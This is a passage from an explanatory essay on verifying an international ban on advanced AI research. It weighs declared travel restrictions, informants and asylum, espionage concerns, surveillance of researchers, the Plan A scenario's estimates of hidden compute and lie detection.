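Governments would more easily accept a duty to declare their restrictions. Each would tell the verifier which AI workers it restricts, on what grounds, and whether the restrictions extend to their relatives. The verifier could check the declaration during its routine visits by asking each employee whether she keeps her own passport and whether she needs permission to use it. Her answers would not reveal anything about her employer's technology.

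This rule removes most innocent explanations for an undeclared restriction, because an honest government that fears theft can declare its restrictions. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a covert project, and the verifier would find an undeclared restriction at half of those 20 and, because of clerical mistakes, at 5 percent of the other 80. That would be 10 guilty companies and 4 innocent ones, so finding an undeclared restriction at a company would raise the verifier's estimate that it has a covert project from 20 percent to 71 percent.

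A guilty government could defeat the rule by declaring a restriction on everyone. To prevent this, the agreement might let each country restrict only, say, 50 AI workers at a time, on condition that the verifier can speak to each of them in private. The government would then have to either leave its covert researchers free to travel or name them as people to interview. Because the list would identify its most valuable staff, the government would want strong guarantees about who could read it.

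### When reporting looks like spying

Governments may regard all this as espionage, which Mulligan notes is a crime nearly everywhere. Baker and colleagues expect governments to be more tolerant of a formal program, because they would have agreed to its rules and could see its limits. Each country would presumably have to change its secrecy laws to make it legal to report at the verifier's office. These changes would protect an engineer who described an undeclared training run there, but not one who took the model's weights.

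Offering informants money and asylum makes that distinction harder to defend. An international body cannot grant asylum, so a country would have to, and the countries most eager to do so would be rivals. A researcher who wanted a job in California could present a trivial complaint as whistleblowing and take her employer's methods with her. Restricting asylum to people whose reports the verifier has confirmed would discourage this, but a genuine informant would have to wait at home during the investigation. Neutral countries could perhaps offer refuge instead, on condition that the informant did not work on AI for some years.

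Intelligence services could also use the visits to recruit sources, because the visits would give foreign officials regular, private access to a country's best engineers. Mulligan argues that AI makes human sources more important, partly because false information will make other sources less reliable. There is a precedent for suspecting such visitors of spying. American officials told the New York Times in January 1999 that US spies had served under cover on the UN teams that inspected Iraq's weapons. Baker and colleagues would leave espionage to the national services that already do it, rather than have an international agency conduct it.

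An informant has reason to distrust the verifier too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. If officials from both countries handled reports, a Chinese or American engineer might be describing her government's violation to a colleague of the people who ordered it. The verifier could let only foreign staff hear each report, but this would make the meeting look even more like espionage to the informant's government.

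### Monitoring that the agreement would need

An agreement that bans some AI research would itself require monitoring researchers. Scher's catalogue of methods includes software that monitors the work devices of high-risk organisations and individuals, AI review of their code, and checks on papers before publication. It also includes sting operations, in which investigators pretend to recruit for a covert project to see who accepts.

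Monitoring software is already common at companies and on classified networks. Scher's proposal would add oversight by outside inspectors, possibly with automated analysis to protect privacy. But logs that could reveal banned research could also reveal that an engineer was searching for evidence of it. Sending the data only to the inspectors would keep employers from learning anything new about their staff, but a government determined to hide a project could install a second copy of the software for itself. It could also claim that the agreement required almost any surveillance, in which case the surveillance would not be evidence that it was hiding something.

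Monitoring AI systems instead of people might reduce this conflict. Scher points out that watching AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections. If these systems did most of the research, a verifier that could inspect all their work would have less need to read engineers' messages.

Heavier criminal penalties could also silence the insiders with the best evidence, unless people who come forward are given immunity. Scher proposes that world leaders declare that taking part in banned research is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders, and encourage people to report it. He cites a 1973 order by the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, that all employees report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, so insiders will sometimes disclose a great deal when their own leader tells them to. But those employees reported to the agency's management, not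 to outsiders. Under Scher's proposal, an engineer who had already worked on a covert project for a year would be confessing to a crime by reporting it.

### Informants in *Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes such a deal in detail. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI research becomes public, and both countries audit the data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports that the scenario's authors expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in data centres too big to hide and the rest can be traced through customer records.

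The authors also estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began a year before the deal. Their median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. A comment on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post explains that this number does not allow for the chance that someone later detects the project. It therefore leaves out the possibility that informants expose the chips once they are in use.

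Informants could make a difference in this scenario because the hidden project would be slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI. On the invented figures above, each person working under strict controls without visits would have a 0.00025 chance of informing per year. If 300 people knew about the project, the chance of ten years' silence would be 0.47, compared with 0.86 for two years. With 30 people, the chance of ten years' silence would be 0.93. Public research could keep the number of people low, since the covert team could copy published methods instead of inventing its own.

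If AI research were public, personnel controls would also be stronger evidence of secret work. A company with few secret methods has less reason to hold its researchers' passports, although it might still restrict people who could steal a model's weights.

The team behind Plan A is less sure of all this than some accounts of its work suggest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up post by co-author Larsen (2026), says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. At the lower end, insiders would have much less time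 to speak.

Larsen wants to speed up work on lie detectors, provided that developers do it openly and no single company or government can control the technology. A reliable detector would let a verifier learn from insiders who do not want to talk, including the small loyal group who would stay silent despite visits and rewards. Scher also suggests sponsoring research on lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because of the potential for abuse. An employer could use a detector to expose informants by asking every engineer who returns from the verifier's office whether she reported anything.
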